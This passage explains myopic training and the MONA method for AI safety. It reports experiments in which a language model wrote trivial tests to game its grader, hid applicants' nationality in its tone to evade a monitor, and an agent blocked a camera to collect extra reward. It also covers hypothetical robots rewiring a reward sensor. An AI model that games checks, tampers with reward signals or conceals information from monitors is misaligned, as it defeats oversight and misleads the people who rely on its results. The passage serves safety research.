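The safety argument also requires the agent not to adopt a hypothesis in which its rewards depend on later events outside the room. To discourage such hypotheses, the agent's prior gives less weight to hypotheses that need more memory to compute. The paper assumes that a hypothesis involving the outside world would need more memory than the true one.

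### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a short horizon to training. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

- ordinary training: reward now + discounted rewards later
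- MONA: reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing the results. The agent can still learn actions whose benefits take a long time to appear, if the overseer can see why they would help.

The researchers tried this on three tasks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was graded on those tests. An automated reviewer checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that even bad programs passed. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

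The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They warn that this may have affected what it explored and learned.

The second task involved simulated loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The designers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

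Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then used the difference in tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance barely changed and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

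The third task took place on a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earned a reward of 1, and every other step lost 0.01. The camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, but an agent that obstructed the camera's view could push in both. Pushing in both is worthwhile if it takes fewer than about 100 extra steps, but only for an agent that counts rewards far enough ahead.

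Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent took into account. With accurate approval, an agent that considered only the next step pushed in one block as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons were long enough for the intended behaviour but too short for blocking the camera.

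MONA works by withholding credit for later rewards, not by keeping the agent from encountering evidence about the reward channel. In the programming task, models under both MONA and ordinary training tried the trick of writing simple tests. Ordinary training strengthened that choice because it led to a high program score one step later, while MONA gave it no credit for the later score.

The safeguard fails if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through tone, and the hidden discrimination returned.

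MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately.

### What a short horizon leaves undiscovered

A short horizon also keeps an agent from correcting a proxy it has already learned. MONA reduces this problem if the overseer understands what the agent is missing. Suppose a robot counts only tonight's reward, and clearing the storeroom would reduce that reward by 10. If the overseer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that clearing it would be worth 1 on each of the next 60 evenings, the overseer can give the action an approval of 12, the expected benefit, and the robot will do it. If the overseer mistakenly gives it an approval of 0, the robot will never learn whether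 clearing the storeroom is worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best behaviour if the overseer's approval equals the rewards that the best possible behaviour would go on to earn. They also prove that if approval equals the rewards that an expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But they doubt that MONA could have found Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which top players at first thought was a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

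Whether a short horizon helps or harms depends on what the feedback tracks. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the true hypothesis about its reward. Testing that hypothesis would lose it 10 units of reward, and acting on the truth would then earn it 1 more unit per evening. If the feedback tracks the whole floor, the test is to clear the storeroom. If it tracks the sensor's signal, the test is to rewire the sensor so that it always reads zero.

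| | Feedback tracks the whole floor | Feedback tracks the sensor's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot counts 30 evenings | The test is worth 6, so the robot declines it and leaves the storeroom dirty. | The test is worth 6, so the robot declines it and keeps cleaning. |
| Robot counts 200 evenings | The test is worth 40. The robot learns to clean the storeroom and gains 190 after the cost. | The test is worth 40. The robot learns that it no longer needs to clean and gains 190 after the cost. |

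The robot does the same calculation in both columns and gains the same extra reward from the longer horizon. With that horizon, the office gets a clean storeroom in one case and no cleaning in the other.

Designers who don't know which column applies may still find a useful horizon between the extremes if the two tests have different costs. If clearing the storeroom cost 2 and rewiring the sensor cost 10, a robot with a horizon between 10 and 50 evenings would run the first test but not the second. The camera task had a similar range of suitable horizons. But if rewiring the sensor cost less than clearing the storeroom, any horizon long enough for the robot to clear the storeroom would also lead it to rewire the sensor.

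### Evidence that builds up across episodes

A short horizon limits how much reward an agent will give up to gather evidence, but the agent can also get evidence without experimenting. The agent in the magic box example might notice that its reward changes slightly when there is glare on the camera's lens. If it remembers earlier episodes, it can accumulate such observations.

Suppose the agent counts only five steps after preparing its sheet of paper. At first it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 in 33, far below the 13 per cent it would need for the test to be worthwhile. If each episode makes the camera hypothesis 1.1 times as likely relative to the box hypothesis, its probability will pass 13 per cent after 17 episodes, and the agent will then run the test even though its horizon hasn't changed.

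Designers could erase the agent's memory between episodes, but then it would also forget what it had learned about its job. The agent in the sealed room partly avoids this dilemma, because knowing more about its reward channel doesn't give it a reason to act outside the room.

Even if a policy has no memory, training can accumulate evidence by updating the network between episodes. If interfering with the reward channel takes one step and raises that step's reward, short-horizon training will reinforce it whenever the policy tries it. An agent can also find a longer scheme by accident if the first part happens to earn a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such schemes, but the possibility prevents them from proving that a short horizon rules out longer schemes.

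A longer horizon can also lead to less reward. In one example, an agent that counts only one step happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while an agent that counts two steps takes a path worth −91. Designers therefore can't assume that each extra step on the horizon makes an agent slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous.

### When short-horizon training doesn't produce a short-horizon agent

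The horizon used in training doesn't determine how far ahead the trained network will plan. For example, language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model trained with MONA could still carry out a multi-step scheme, because MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would have provided. They cite Richard Ngo's warning that a network may learn to plan on its own. A model could also have acquired long-term aims before MONA training, for instance from developers' efforts to give it a particular character.

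The planning horizon is another part of an agent's goal that training may leave ambiguous. If the overseer's approval accurately predicts later rewards, an agent that pursues immediate approval and one that pursues later reward will choose the same actions. They will receive equal scores in training, as the CoinRun agents did whether they were heading for the coin or the wall. To tell the two apart, designers would need situations in which an action the overseer disapproves of leads to more reward later, and episodes long enough for that reward to arrive.
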